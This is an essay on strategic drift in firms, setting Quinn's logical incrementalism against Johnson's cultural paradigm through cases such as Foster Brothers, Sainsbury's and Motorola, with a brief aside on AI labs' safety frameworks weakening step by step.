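# Strategic drift in firms and in AI labs' safety commitments

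## Incremental strategy and Johnson's objection to it

Strategic drift occurs when a firm keeps making small changes but its strategy gradually, and often unnoticed, falls out of line with its environment. Gerry Johnson, a professor of strategic management at the Cranfield School of Management in England, developed the idea in the late 1980s. A firm's strategy, in Johnson's sense, is its long-term direction, which is roughly what it sells, to whom, and what it relies on to do so better than its rivals. Its environment is everything outside the firm that affects whether that direction is profitable, such as customers' tastes, competitors, technology and the law.

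The idea of strategic drift grew out of an argument about incrementalism, which is making strategy in small steps that each build on the last. A retailer, for example, adds a product line, opens a few shops in a new region or drops a supplier, but rarely redesigns itself from scratch. Both sides of the argument agreed that firms work this way most of the time. They disagreed about whether small steps are a sensible way to keep up with a changing world, or whether firms that rely on them fall behind even as they keep making changes.

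Incrementalism began as an idea about government. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, imagined an official in charge of policy on inflation. In theory, the official could rank every value at stake and compare every possible policy, even abolishing all prices and markets, but might instead simply aim to keep prices level and ignore most of the rest. In his later work, Lindblom described policy-making as a series of small repairs made by many people without central coordination, in which "continual nibbling is a substitute for a good bite". Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel (1998), in *The Learning School*, a chapter of their book *Strategy Safari*, point out that it is hard to call someone who works this way a strategist, since nothing in the process combines the small changes into a direction.

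### Quinn's logical incrementalism

James Brian Quinn, of the Amos Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth College, thought that somebody in a company did pull its separate decisions together into a strategy. He studied how ten major corporations had significantly changed strategy. He published the results in three articles between 1977 and 1980, and then in a book, *Strategies for Change: Logical Incrementalism* (1980). According to Mintzberg and colleagues, he began by believing that organisations do arrive at strategies as integrated wholes, and he interviewed chief executives to find out how.

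Quinn (1982), in *Managing strategies incrementally*, reported that formal planning systems rarely produced a large company's overall strategy. He found some very refined analysis within the process of forming strategy, but the process as a whole was fragmented and relied a good deal on intuition. Decisions inside the firm and events outside it together slowly changed what senior managers agreed made sense.

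So far, this account resembles Lindblom's. Quinn added the claim that good executives work this way on purpose, choosing small steps to learn and to win support when they cannot know how things will turn out. This is why he called the approach "logical" incrementalism. The publisher's summary of *Managing Strategic Change*, the last of the three articles, describes it as "a sort of purposeful 'muddling'".

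Quinn's *Managing Strategic Change* (1980) lists the reasons for proceeding incrementally, several of which concern knowledge. An executive considering a big move does not know how customers and competitors will react, and more analysis at headquarters may not help. A small move gets a reaction that the executive can use to plan the next one. Quinn called this interactive learning between the enterprise and its environments. Delaying commitment also guards against premature closure, where a firm commits early, builds momentum, and then finds that it has been heading the wrong way.

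Timing also matters, because a large company's strategy is made up of part-strategies, which Quinn called subsystems, each with its own timetable. There may be one for diversification, another for reorganisation and another for relations with outsiders. A company may have to buy a business in the month when its owner wants to sell, while a reorganisation can take years. The board could not sensibly settle everything at once, so the top executives have to keep a consistent pattern in mind as each decision comes up.

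The remaining reasons are about people. Any important change meets resistance, and the employees who must carry it out often know things that the executives do not. They are also unlikely to commit fully to a plan they did not help make. Quinn cited the organisational theorist Chris Argyris, who had noticed that when a company president introduced major decisions from the top, discussion was "less than open" and commitment "less than complete", even if the executives told the president otherwise.

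One executive described the process as starting from "general concerns, vaguely felt", which the executive turned over until a conclusion seemed to make sense for the company. Quinn thought this was perhaps the most articulate short account he had. He later drew advice for managers from his research, which Mintzberg and colleagues reprint in condensed form. The earliest signs of trouble seldom arrive through official reports, so a good manager uses personal contacts to learn of problems that the organisation screens from those at the top. The manager asks questions, collects options and avoids anything irreversible. If a broad change would provoke too much opposition, several small programmes may get through and, with luck, merge later. At some point the executive commits firmly to one version of the strategy, then starts unsettling it again so that it does not become rigid. Quinn admitted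 that this last step is psychologically difficult.

Mintzberg and colleagues noticed an ambiguity in this account. The executive may be working out the strategy step by step, or may already know what it should be and be manoeuvring a reluctant company towards it. Quinn wanted both, with leaders promoting a vision that is itself still changing. But the balance between them strongly affects whether small steps keep a firm in touch with its market. An executive who is mostly manoeuvring learns how much change the company will accept, but may learn very little about whether the change is a good idea.

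Quinn's study also provides little evidence about firms that took small steps and failed, because his interviewees ran large, successful corporations. In a note to the 1980 article, he mentioned that crises had occurred at some stage in almost all the strategies he investigated. He set these crises aside, arguing that crisis management should not be the focus of effective strategic management. That seems right as advice, but it leaves a gap in his description of how strategies change. If nearly every one of these changes involved a crisis, it is hard to tell how far the small steps would have got without one.

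### Johnson's objection

Johnson made his case in a 1987 book, *Strategic Change and the Management Process*, and then in several papers. *Rethinking incrementalism* (Johnson, 1988) used a longitudinal study, which follows its subject over time, to recast the idea. The clearest short version is *Managing Strategic Change* (Johnson, 1992), which has the same title as Quinn's article.

Johnson accepts that organisations go through long periods in which past decisions shape later ones, and that fundamental shifts are infrequent. He also accepts that managers often describe their own work much as Quinn did. But he warns against assuming that managers practise the logical incrementalism they espouse, and even more strongly against basing advice to other managers on what they espouse. People asked to explain a run of small decisions will give reasons, which can be honest even if they were formed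 afterwards. On this view, logical incrementalism "can be seen as a rationalization" of something else.

Johnson starts from the fact that a firm's strategy has a direction that needs explaining. A management team that merely coped with one mess after another would not produce a strategy, except by chance, so if ten years of a firm's decisions line up, something guided them. Quinn thought the top team consciously steered them, but Johnson thinks the guide is more likely to be the managers' shared experience, above all the core beliefs about the firm and its surroundings that they take for granted, which he calls the paradigm. Managers understand a new situation in terms of those beliefs and reach for a response that has worked before. That response is usually close to what the firm is already doing, so the strategy moves in small steps even if nobody is testing anything.

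Johnson (1989), in *Leadership, Symbolic Action and Strategic Change*, drew on research into how managers think to make this plausible. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals reason at work, had argued that a practitioner makes sense of an apparently unique situation by seeing it as something already in his repertoire. Johnson also used the organisational psychologist Karl Weick's idea that managers decide on the basis of past experience and then treat what they have done as confirming that experience. Managers could repeat this cycle for years without discovering that their experience was out of date.

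A menswear retailer in the 1992 article shows how alike the two kinds of small step can look. It had done very well in the 1970s by selling cheap clothes in large volumes, but suffered badly in the early 1980s as its competitors revived. Its managers decided that it should become more fashionable. They copied clothes from British boutiques, had cheaper versions made in the Far East, and used the company's existing low-cost distribution to sell them below competitors' prices. Johnson thinks this continued the old strategy, even though it looked like a Quinn-style experiment, a limited and affordable try at a new direction. The managers had not changed the shops, the service or the basic quality of the range, and they had not started from what customers expected.

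Quinn knew that organisations screen out unwelcome news, and he cited earlier work on how people inside a firm may unconsciously bias information towards the views they value. His remedy was an alert executive with good contacts. That works if the people screening out the news are below the executive. Johnson argues that the screening may come from beliefs the executives themselves share. Better contacts will not help much then, because the news reaches the executives and they explain it away. This seems to be the main disagreement between the two, more than the size of the steps.

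But Johnson shows only that we would see small steps on either account. He does not show that Quinn's executives were rationalising, and his wording ("can be seen as") is suitably careful. The three companies in his 1992 article are also unrepresentative: the menswear retailer, a consultancy that its new senior partners thought had lost focus, and a regional newspaper threatened by free papers. Perhaps Quinn was right to see skill in the successful firms he studied, and Johnson was right to see habit in firms under strain.

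A later survey lends some support to that. Bailey, Johnson and Daniels, in *Validation of a multi-dimensional measure of strategy development processes*, tested a questionnaire on 5,332 managers, with scales for six ways an organisation's strategy might develop. "Incrementalism" and "cultural" were separate scales, alongside planning, politics, command and choices forced on the firm from outside, and a factor analysis (a statistical check on which answers go together) supported the division. So managers do seem to distinguish between moving step by step and following the organisation's culture, and a firm could presumably do some of each. But a questionnaire records what managers report about themselves, and Johnson had already explained why such reports should be treated with caution.

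### When the environment changes quickly

In quiet times it would be very hard to tell which account was right. If customers want more or less what they wanted last year, a careful experimenter and a manager acting from habit will make much the same adjustments. The two accounts predict different adjustments when conditions outside the firm change faster.

If Quinn is right, a faster-moving environment should change the steps a firm takes. The small moves are probes, so they start producing surprising results, and the executives respond by trying something different. They have kept some resources in reserve and shortened the lines of decision for this purpose. We would expect the firm to change direction before its results collapse, and to build a large change from pieces already under way. It might still fail if the world moved faster than anyone could learn, but its managers would probably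 know they were losing.

If Johnson is right, managers keep taking much the same incremental steps as before. They dismiss a rival's success as a passing aberration, or treat a new problem as an old one and apply the old remedy. Some of these remedies work for a while because the firm is good at them, and the short-term improvement makes the whole approach look sound. Meanwhile, the strategy fits the environment less and less. Fundamental change comes late, usually after performance has fallen too far to explain away.

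So to tell which kind of firm one is looking at, it is more useful to find a time when evidence went against something the managers firmly believed, and see whether they then acted differently. Neither the size of the steps nor the managers' own account of them settles the question.

Johnson holds that managers respond to an environment that is "essentially internally constructed", and in the 1989 paper he puts "objective" in quotation marks when he writes of strategy falling out of line with the "objective" environment. If the environment is partly in the managers' heads, what is the strategy drifting away from? Johnson answers that outside forces affect a firm's performance whatever its managers believe about them. That is reasonable enough, but his account then relies heavily on performance. Managers finally see the gap between strategy and environment through poor results, and Johnson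 thinks that this can take very many years.

The same worry can arise about frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab's safety framework sets out which model capabilities would require which protections, and what the lab will do if those protections are missing. Suppose that a lab occasionally makes small revisions to its framework and explains each one as something it has learned. Quinn's executives would have given the same explanation, and it may be true. But the lab would also give that explanation if its commitments were weakening under commercial pressure without anyone having decided to abandon them, and its sales, unlike the menswear retailer's, might rise throughout.

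## How shared assumptions filter evidence and limit a firm's responses

Johnson thinks managers often receive bad news about their firm but misread it, because they interpret it through the beliefs that make up their paradigm. Managers may disagree about a great deal. Johnson supposes only that most of them share some core beliefs, which they learned over their years in the firm and which seem to them too obvious to state. An outsider can often see these beliefs more easily than the managers can.

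In the 1992 article he describes the paradigm as both "a device for interpretation and a formula for action". Suppose that a clothes shop's sales fall. A manager who believes that retailing is about buying will think that the buyers chose the wrong stock and need to choose better. A manager who believes that people go to shops they enjoy being in might wonder whether the changing rooms are unpleasant. The sales figures are consistent with both explanations, so each manager relies on an existing view of what makes a shop succeed.

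### How managers discount a signal

Managers receive far more information than they can weigh afresh, and much of it conflicts. Johnson argues that they sort it by what they already believe. They readily absorb news that fits their beliefs. They may dismiss news that does not fit as an aberration, or play down the research behind it. They may also accept that the news is true but not see that it affects their firm. For example, a manager can know that young men are spending more on fashion and still believe that those young men are other firms' customers.

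Johnson's 1989 paper supports this with psychological research, citing a 1982 review in which Sara Kiesler and Lee Sproull listed several habits of thought that protect a manager's core beliefs. Managers infer causes that are not there. They give too much weight to the reasons for carrying on and too little to the reasons against. They also see a connection between two rare events that merely coincided, so a buyer who made one spectacular deal in a record year may conclude that the deal caused the year's success.

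Managers may learn only from certain kinds of mistakes. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön used the term "single-loop learning" for correcting only what one's existing beliefs define as errors. For example, a buyer who paid too much for shirts learns to pay less, but never finds out that the price was not the problem. Argyris and Schön also showed that people find such beliefs very hard to change, even when they can state them and see that they should change them. If so, pointing out a paradigm to the managers who hold it will often not be enough to change it.

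Watching the rest of the industry may not help much either. Peter Grinyer and J.-C. Spender, who studied mature businesses, argued that managers across an industry tend to share a "recipe", a set of beliefs about what is realistic and what a given kind of spending will achieve. A firm that compares itself with rivals who use the same recipe will mostly find its own beliefs confirmed.

### Foster Brothers

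Johnson's 1992 article calls the menswear retailer only "Company A", but it is almost certainly Foster Brothers, a chain based in the English Midlands. His 1989 paper names Foster Brothers and describes the same success in the 1970s, fall in the early 1980s and "working lad" customer. In both papers, people at the firm tell stories about a "mafia" that drove out those who did not fit in, and an executive makes much the same remark about employees having to "wear" the new strategy. A library catalogue also lists "Foster Brothers – Management" as a subject of Johnson's book, *Strategic Change and the Management Process* (1987).

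By most accounts, William Foster opened his first shop in Pontefract, Yorkshire, in 1876. He later moved the business to Birmingham. According to Building Our Past's *Foster Brothers* (2021), a history of the chain, it mainly sold cheap ready-made clothes to men and boys on low incomes. It had 146 branches in 1939 and 225 in 1968, when it opened a headquarters and warehouse at Solihull, near Birmingham, that could supply 700 shops.

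Between 1968 and 1973, the share of Foster Brothers' clothes made in Britain fell from 80% to 45%, and the share from its own factories fell from 40% to 13%, as the firm turned to imports from Hong Kong and elsewhere. So the firm could make large and fairly quick changes, at least when they meant buying the same sort of clothes more cheaply for the same customers.

This approach worked well in the 1970s, partly because, as Johnson notes, Foster Brothers benefited from the poor performance of the menswear tailors while they tried to adjust their own strategies. Burton, the best known of them, had built its business on suits from its own factories. It began stocking ties only in 1969 and shirts in 1974, and it closed most of its factories during the 1970s and early 1980s, as Building Our Past's *The Story of Montague Burton* (2017) recounts. A Foster Brothers manager who watched sales rise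 through that decade had good reason to credit the firm's buyers, and would have found it hard to tell how much of the rise came from Burton's troubles.

Foster Brothers' competitors then recovered. Johnson does not name them, but Burton started Top Man, a chain for young men, in 1978. Hepworth, another old menswear chain, turned its shops into branches of Next between 1982 and 1985, according to Building Our Past's *The Legacy of J. Hepworth & Son* (2017). Foster Brothers' profits then fell, though neither of Johnson's two papers gives a figure.

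When the firm's managers later wrote down what they had been taking for granted, their list began with selling to "the working lad's market". They thought volume was vital, operations had to be cheap, and experienced, loyal staff mattered. They also believed that retailing was about buying ("we sell what we buy"), which made the shop a place to dispose of whatever the buyers had bought. Johnson points out that the list omits what the shops were like to be in and how staff treated customers.

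The firm commissioned market research, and its managers read the reports but reinterpreted them to fit their assumptions about how to trade. Johnson gives no example, but if researchers had found that young men thought the shops dull, a manager who believed in buying might have taken this as a request for livelier shirts. The firm also brought in outsiders to move it towards fashion, but they did not last long.

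### The order in which managers respond to decline

Some managers at Foster Brothers came to recognise, at least intellectually, that the firm's culture was holding them back, but this did not lead them straight to a new strategy. Johnson thinks managers facing a decline usually start with what is most familiar and move away from it only when it fails.

Managers first try to carry out the existing strategy better, perhaps by tightening controls. This is comfortable because they can blame carelessness without admitting that anyone was wrong about the business. Johnson does not describe a separate round of tightening at Foster Brothers, but its managers already watched costs and margins closely, so it would have come naturally to them.

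If tighter controls do not work, managers may change the strategy without changing the paradigm, as Foster Brothers did when it tried to move into fashion. The plan to sell cheap copies of boutique clothes gave more work to its buyers, whom the firm already thought important, and asked very little of anyone else. Even so, Johnson describes the shift towards fashion as "painfully slow".

Managers are likely to question the paradigm itself only when a new strategy based on it has clearly failed. In the early 1980s, a small group of executives at Foster Brothers worked with a consultant to set up a separate organisation to develop shops that looked quite different. Staff came to accept the new approach more through symbolic acts than through argument. According to Building Our Past, the firm had refurbished its 400 menswear shops by 1985.

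Open-minded managers might also respond in this order. Tightening up is cheap, quick and easy to reverse, and Quinn might well have recommended it as a first move. It may be all that is needed if profits fall because of waste or a bad season. The evidence for a paradigm at Foster Brothers is how the managers treated information that should have moved them on to the next response. They had the research and had hired people who thought differently, but they read the research as support for what they were doing, and the people left.

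### The cultural web

Johnson thinks that ordinary arrangements inside a firm keep confirming its paradigm, so a good argument alone may not change it. He calls these arrangements the cultural web and sorts them under six headings: stories, symbols, routines and rituals, control systems, organisation and power. He often asks managers to fill in the headings for their own firm, an exercise he calls a culture audit. The managers of Foster Brothers did this in the mid to late 1980s.

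Their stories celebrated the big buying deals and paternal leaders, usually chairmen, of the past. A recruit would learn from them that buyers were the heroes of the business. Johnson cites the organisational researcher Alan Wilkins, who argued that people more readily believe what they hear as a story. Staff also told stories about more recent "villainous" leaders who had helped to cause the firm's problems. These stories may also have protected the paradigm, because staff who blamed bad leaders didn't need to ask whether retailing really was about buying.

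The symbols were mostly marks of rank. Executive directors had their own corridor. Senior executives were known by their initials, and the chairman was called "Sir". The directors shared their dining room with certain senior executives, but the managers doing the audit could not work out how those executives were chosen. Parking spaces were marked with names and numbers, which everyone strictly observed. An employee who has to call the chairman "Sir" is unlikely to tell him that his idea of retailing is out of date.

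Routines and rituals taught people how to behave. Outsiders served "an apprenticeship until they conform", and managers called someone who had been through it "Fosterized". The company insisted on its own way of dressing a window and promoting merchandise. It promoted people only within their own function, so a buyer could reach the top without having worked in another part of the firm. People could question a decision only within limits. As one manager said, "you can challenge provided I feel comfortable".

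The managers also listed "long established" sourcing in the Far East among their routines. But the firm had moved to large-scale imports only after 1968, so the practice was less than twenty years old when they wrote this. Managers can apparently come to take a practice for granted within a single career, even one that they or their immediate predecessors chose deliberately.

A firm's control systems affect which problems its managers notice. Foster Brothers measured margins, using systems that its managers described as "proven", rigid and complex. Its Solihull headquarters had a computer for stock control from the start. Building Our Past explains that shop staff removed a tag from each item they sold and sent it back for scanning. Head office could therefore see which clothes people had bought, but not how many customers had found nothing they wanted and gone to Top Man. A firm with such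 a system could have excellent data on its sales and still learn little about the sales it was losing.

The organisation's buying and store operations were separate departments, each reporting to its own director. A shop manager who heard complaints every Saturday had no easy route to the buyer who could act on them, except through the board. The board made decisions from the top down and had "fingers in every pie".

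The managers regarded the chairman as all-powerful, "but nicely". Head office had more power than the shops, experienced insiders had more than newcomers, and the main menswear business had more than the "peripheral" ones, which by 1983 presumably included Adams (children's clothes) and Millets (leisurewear and camping equipment). Johnson expects the most powerful group in a firm to be the one most closely associated with the paradigm. Because managers in this firm believed in buying, that group was the buying executives.

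Johnson's web shows why it would be difficult to change Foster Brothers one piece at a time. If a new director had persuaded the board to care about service in the shops, the firm might still have changed very little. The control systems would still have measured margins, so a shop manager who spent money on service would have looked worse. The promotion rules would have kept anyone from the shops out of buying, and staff would have gone on telling stories about great deals in the Far East.

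### Why analysis provokes political resistance

Johnson expects managers to respond politically to good evidence about the market at least as often as they reconsider their views, because the evidence also bears on who should have power in the firm. People who try to change a firm often assume instead that its managers will reconsider.

At Foster Brothers, the buying executives were powerful because everyone believed that their expertise drove the firm's success. A report showing that customers chose shops for their atmosphere and service would have threatened that power, and more so if the evidence was strong. If the board had accepted it, money and authority would have moved from the buyers to people who understood shops. The buyers could have resisted the report in good faith, since they had spent their working lives succeeding at buying and presumably believed in it.

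Johnson writes that such groups may defend themselves by, for example, questioning the competence of whoever proposes the new idea, withholding information, controlling who gets hired, or using rituals of intimidation to bring a dissenter into line. His 1992 article describes a roughly similar case at a consultancy, a partnership linked to an accountancy practice that prided itself on taking any job and avoiding risk. When someone tried to introduce a revised strategy, some of the most senior partners resisted because they saw it as a threat to the partnership structure and the firm's professional character.

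Rejecting research can also be reasonable. Market research can be badly done, and consultants can repeat the advice they gave their last client. An experienced buyer who rejects a report may know something the researchers do not. It is hard to use Johnson's account to distinguish this buyer from one who is protecting a position, because both would say that the researchers do not understand the trade. The distinction is easier to make if managers have said in advance what evidence would change their minds, but in most firms they have not.

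### The regional newspaper

The regional newspaper business in Johnson's 1992 article had long dominated its local market with its evening paper. Besides free papers, it now faced competitors moving in from other regions. The local population was changing, and fewer people felt loyal to the paper. The managers who carried out the culture audit found they had been assuming that their paid daily would always exist and that readers would pay for news.

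Some of the younger managers suggested that the main purpose of the business was to create an effective advertising medium. They had a good case, as most of the revenue came from advertising. Their idea would also have made the free papers easier to understand, because giving up what readers would pay in order to reach more of them makes much more sense if the business is selling advertising than if it is selling news. But their colleagues set the idea aside because "we are a newspaper".

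The newspaper company's awkward evidence was in its own accounts, whereas Foster Brothers' came from outside, in reports about customers. The newspaper's managers must have seen this evidence regularly, since their control systems revolved around targets and budgets, but its implications conflicted with the belief that they worked for a newspaper. Johnson thinks the printing presses, the street vendors and the stories of scoops reinforced that belief among employees.

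The work also left little time for such questions. Staff made the newspaper in hours and minutes, and the managers described themselves as "slaves to time". They took pride in long hours and a macho style. The chief executive was autocratic, and the production, commercial and editorial departments were rivals. A commercial manager who understood advertisers had few chances to explain them to an editor. The case illustrates how managers dismiss an idea, but Johnson does not report what became of the newspaper, so readers cannot tell whether the managers were wrong.

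### The paradigm as a source of strength

A firm has reason to keep its paradigm. Johnson says that, at its best, a paradigm captures the organisation's special skills, and with them its hope of an advantage over competitors. Foster Brothers was good at buying cheap clothes in bulk. Because its managers agreed that this was the business, they could open hundreds of similar shops without debating what each one was for. According to Building Our Past, the firm bought the rainwear chain Stone-Dri in 1973 and, when the chain failed, turned most of its shops into Foster Brothers branches. Having a ready answer like this saves a lot of time, as long as customers still want what the firm sells.

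Equipment and routines also tie a firm to its beliefs. Johnson quotes the economist David Teece, who held that a firm's capabilities depend very largely on where it has been and what it has done. A competitor could not have copied Foster Brothers' suppliers, warehouse and buying experience in a season, but Foster Brothers could not quickly replace them either. Because its warehouse was built to supply 700 shops, the firm had a strong reason to keep believing in selling at high volume.

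Shared beliefs can also make people work harder and adapt more readily. Wilkins and another organisational researcher, William Ouchi, argued that members of a closely knit organisation adapt with great energy as long as they can keep their basic assumptions. They have trouble when conditions change so much that adapting would violate those assumptions. Foster Brothers' move to Hong Kong suppliers and its later difficulty with fashion both fit this argument quite well. Former employees who commented under the Building Our Past article remember fellowship, good training and pride in the company. The induction that "Fosterized" them may well have been part of the reason.

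This makes it hard to tell when a paradigm has become a problem. Much the same beliefs made Foster Brothers money in 1975 and held it back in 1982, and a manager who had abandoned them in 1975 would probably have harmed the firm. The competition had changed by 1982, but the managers saw it mainly through those beliefs.

### What one firm can establish

Johnson's research on menswear seems to have begun with his doctoral thesis, *The process of strategic change* (Johnson, 1984). He interviewed managers at one firm at length in 1980 and again in 1983 to trace thirteen years of its strategy, and compared these interviews with similar ones at two other companies. The thesis summary does not name the firm, but the dates match what he later wrote about Foster Brothers.

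Profit figures alone would not show that Foster Brothers had commissioned market research, or that its managers had read the reports and drawn the wrong lesson. A study like this can follow that process. Johnson also interviewed the managers in 1980 and again in 1983, before and after much of the decline, so he could compare what they said each time. This helps because managers interviewed only after a failure tend to remember having expected it.

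Foster Brothers is also a counterexample to the claim that managers will change course once they have the information they need, assuming that Johnson has described the firm correctly. Showing how common such firms are requires studying many of them.

It also cannot easily show that the paradigm caused the fall in profits. Britain was in recession in the early 1980s, and other retailers suffered too. NZPA's *Retail giant's profits plunge as U.K. recession bites*, a news agency report from August 1980, reports that half-year pre-tax profit at Woolworth, the general store chain, fell to £291,000 from more than £16 million a year earlier. Woolworth's board blamed a long downturn in consumer spending. Foster Brothers, which sold clothes to men on low incomes, was probably exposed to the same downturn. A Foster Brothers director who blamed the economy in 1981 would have been at least partly right,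 and would have found it difficult to tell how much of the fall had other causes.

Comparing Foster Brothers with similar firms would help to separate the two explanations. If Burton's and Hepworth's profits held up in the years when Foster Brothers' fell, the recession could not fully explain the fall. Johnson does not make that comparison in either of his two papers, though he does discuss Burton in the 1989 paper. Burton's chief executive, Ralph Halpern, saw the need for change in the mid-1970s and described the company's main factory as "a feudal castle" that had to go. So a menswear firm with a long history and strong traditions could change. But Burton was already ailing by then, which fits Johnson's view that managers question a paradigm only after results have got worse.

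The culture audit also has weaknesses. The managers carried it out in the mid to late 1980s, after the decline, when they already knew something had gone wrong and had probably heard several theories about why. They also filled in headings that Johnson had devised. Managers who are asked for stories, symbols and rituals will find some, even at a thriving company. The exercise cannot show that these six things protect a paradigm, or that Foster Brothers had more of them than its competitors did, though it may be very useful for getting managers to talk about their assumptions.

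Some evidence suggests that the researchers and outsiders had been right about the shops. Johnson reports that the redesigned shops succeeded and that senior executives who had doubted them changed their minds. He adds that stories passed around the shop network magnified the success, so the staff's enthusiasm is not a reliable measure of it.

The firm's later history does not settle the question. In 1985, a rival retailer, Ward White, made an unsolicited bid, and Foster Brothers accepted a counterbid of £113 million from Sears, a British group that owned shoe shops and department stores. The price is weak evidence of how well the menswear shops had recovered, because Sears was buying a group of over 700 shops that included Adams and Millets, as Swan notes in *Sears plc*, a company history. Building Our Past records that the Sears menswear division did not thrive. In 1992, Sears sold what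 remained of Foster's and a sister chain to a management team for £1. Sears kept Adams and Millets, along with the freehold and long-leasehold properties, for which the new owners had to pay rent.

The reduced company lost £2.1 million on sales of £95 million in 1997, according to *Fosters placed in adminstration after banks withdraw support* (Cope, 1998). In March 1998 it went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, and blamed a trend towards sportswear and branded goods. Five months later, The Independent's *Vote on Fosters* (1998) reported that about 40 shops were left, down from more than 170. The business stopped trading around 2002.

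Design Week's *JHP and Section D formats under threat* quotes a spokeswoman for the administrators as saying that fashions had changed while Fosters went on concentrating on denim and casual clothes. Meanwhile, the company had been paying designers to rework its shops. The collapse of 1998 may have been another case of drift like that of the 1980s, this time with the firm updating its shops but not its clothes. However, the firm had also changed owners twice by then, and it had debts and rent to pay on shops that it used to own. Some former employees blame Sears for its end. Johnson's interviews stopped fifteen years before the collapse, and nobody seems to have asked the later managers what they took for granted.

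## How a firm falls behind unnoticed until a crisis

A firm whose managers hold outdated beliefs may stay profitable for years, and by the time its results fall, the problem may be much harder to fix. Johnson divides the usual course of events into phases.

### Three modes and four phases

A graph in Johnson's 1992 article plots the amount of change in a firm over time and divides the firm's history into three "modes". The first is incremental change, during which the firm drifts. The second, flux, begins as people in the firm recognise the drift. The firm then has no clear direction, and its managers argue about what to do. Johnson says the third mode, radical change that replaces the paradigm, will "perhaps" follow.

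Later editions of Johnson's textbook have four phases. *Fundamentals of Strategy* (Johnson, Scholes and Whittington, 2009), a shorter version of the textbook, divides the period of small steps in two. In the first phase the steps keep pace with the environment, and in the second, called drift, they fall behind. The third phase is flux. In the fourth, the firm dies, another firm takes it over, or it goes through radical change, called transformational change. Foster Brothers arguably went through all three of these outcomes, first redesigning its shops, then being sold to Sears, and finally becoming insolvent. The textbook's thirteenth edition, *Exploring Strategy* (Whittington, Angwin and colleagues, 2023), still has a section on strategic drift.

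The extra phase is useful because a firm can behave exactly the same way before and during drift. Johnson and colleagues see nothing wrong with small changes when the market is also changing slowly. The trouble starts when the environment starts changing faster, which can happen gradually.

One example is Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain that was among the world's most successful retailers until the early 1990s. It sold better food than its competitors at reasonable prices. Under a series of chief executives from the Sainsbury family, it added product lines, enlarged its stores and spread to new areas without departing from that formula. Meanwhile, over many years, Tesco, a cheaper rival, gained market share, and competitors built larger stores, sold more non-food goods and changed their distribution. Sainsbury's managers went on believing that their customers were loyal and would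 recognise better quality.

### What hides the gap

Drift is hard to see partly because a drifting firm can still be changing, as Sainsbury's was throughout this period. Johnson notes that managers in such a firm can point to these changes when critics accuse them of standing still. Sainsbury's managers could have pointed to the new products and bigger stores. But whether a firm is keeping up depends on how fast it changes compared with its environment, and managers have no reliable way to measure that.

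Familiar remedies also hide the gap because they often bring short-term gains. When the old approach has just produced a good quarter, it is harder to argue for an unfamiliar one that has no results yet.

The third reason is that a firm's results worsen only some time after its strategy stops suiting its environment. Customers may stay out of loyalty, and the firm can protect its profits by cutting costs or working harder.

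One example is the New York Stock Exchange's move from floor trading to electronic trading, which Zimmermann studied in *Dynamics of Organizational Adaptation, Inertia, and Routines* (2009). The first purely electronic exchange in the United States opened in Cincinnati in the late 1970s, and large investors increasingly wanted to trade faster than people on a floor could. For years the New York exchange made only limited concessions to them. For example, it developed an automatic trading service but restricted the size and frequency of the orders customers could place through it. It still kept about 80% of the trading in its listed shares.

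The exchange finally switched to mostly electronic trading between 2006 and 2007. Its share of trading fell to 44% by September 2007 and 29% by June 2008. So for decades managers had very little warning from its market share, and much of the decline came after they had begun the switch. This doesn't show that the switch was a mistake, since customers may have been acting on years of dissatisfaction, and new trading regulations came in at about the same time.

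Sometimes the change that threatens a firm even improves its results. Motorola, an American electronics company, had 60% of the US mobile phone market in 1994. Its analogue phones were expensive and bulky, and it sold them mainly to business people. Digital networks had less interference and could serve more subscribers, which made a mass market for phones possible. Motorola had its own digital technology, but it licensed it to Nokia and Ericsson and kept making analogue phones. Johnson and colleagues, drawing on a study by the management researcher Sydney Finkelstein, report that Motorola's sales grew by an average of 27% a year between 1992 and 1995, and its profits by 58%. By 1998 its market share was down to 34%, and it had to lay off 20,000 people.

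Motorola's managers should have realized from the growing royalties paid by Nokia and Ericsson that digital phones were selling well, but those royalties also added to Motorola's income. The network operators had even told the company directly that it was wrong. Anyone who took those customers seriously could have seen the gap, but Motorola's strong results made the operators easy to ignore.

A manager who notices a change in the market still has to judge whether it will last. Johnson and colleagues are fairly sympathetic, since it would be foolish to abandon a winning strategy because of a fad or a temporary fall in demand, and a trend that looks obvious ten years later may not have looked obvious at the time. They add that a firm's good relationships can hold it back, because a new strategy may mean different suppliers, customers or skills. The firms that worked on the New York exchange's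 trading floor stood to lose from electronic trading, and they owned the exchange.

Competitors and financial analysts eventually work out that the firm has drifted. Johnson and colleagues think its results can then worsen rapidly, even after a long period of reassuring figures.

### Why flux lowers performance further

Even after a firm's managers admit that something is wrong, they may agree on little else, which can delay recovery. Some will want to rebuild the firm around what it has always done well, while others think those skills are now worthless. Shareholders press for action, chief executives come and go, and the strategy changes without any consistent direction. If a retailer's directors spend six months cutting prices and the next six making the shops more luxurious, they will have paid for two changes and may not benefit from either.

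The disagreement also becomes known outside the boardroom. The share price may fall again, good managers may prefer to work elsewhere, and customers may become less loyal. The firm then has less money and fewer capable people when it most needs them.

Cost cutting can make this worse. Sammut-Bonnici, in the encyclopedia entry *strategic drift* (2014), calls falling performance a late signal that managers detect once the damage is done. She adds that they tend to respond with cuts that harm the firm's long-term performance. Cuts are tempting because the savings show up quickly in the accounts, whereas spending on new products may not earn anything for years.

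Still, some of this argument is probably necessary. If Johnson is right that managers question their paradigm only after strategies based on it have clearly failed, a firm with no flux might be one where nobody was questioning anything. He gives no figures for what flux costs or how long it lasts.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation, which is not Johnson's and uses invented units, shows why timing matters. Suppose we could measure the positions of the environment and a firm's strategy on the same scale, and both start at zero. The environment moves 2 units a year for five years and then 5 units a year. The firm can move at most 3 units a year without giving up its paradigm.

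For the first five years the firm keeps up easily. From year six it moves as fast as it can, but its results hold up until the end of year eight. Then they fall, and during the next two years of flux the firm moves only 1 unit a year. The last column of the table shows how far the firm would have to move to catch up within the following year, which is the existing gap plus the 5 units the environment will move that year.

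| End of year | Environment | Strategy | Gap | Move needed to catch up next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| 7 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 25 | 19 | 6 | 11 |
| 9 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 19 |

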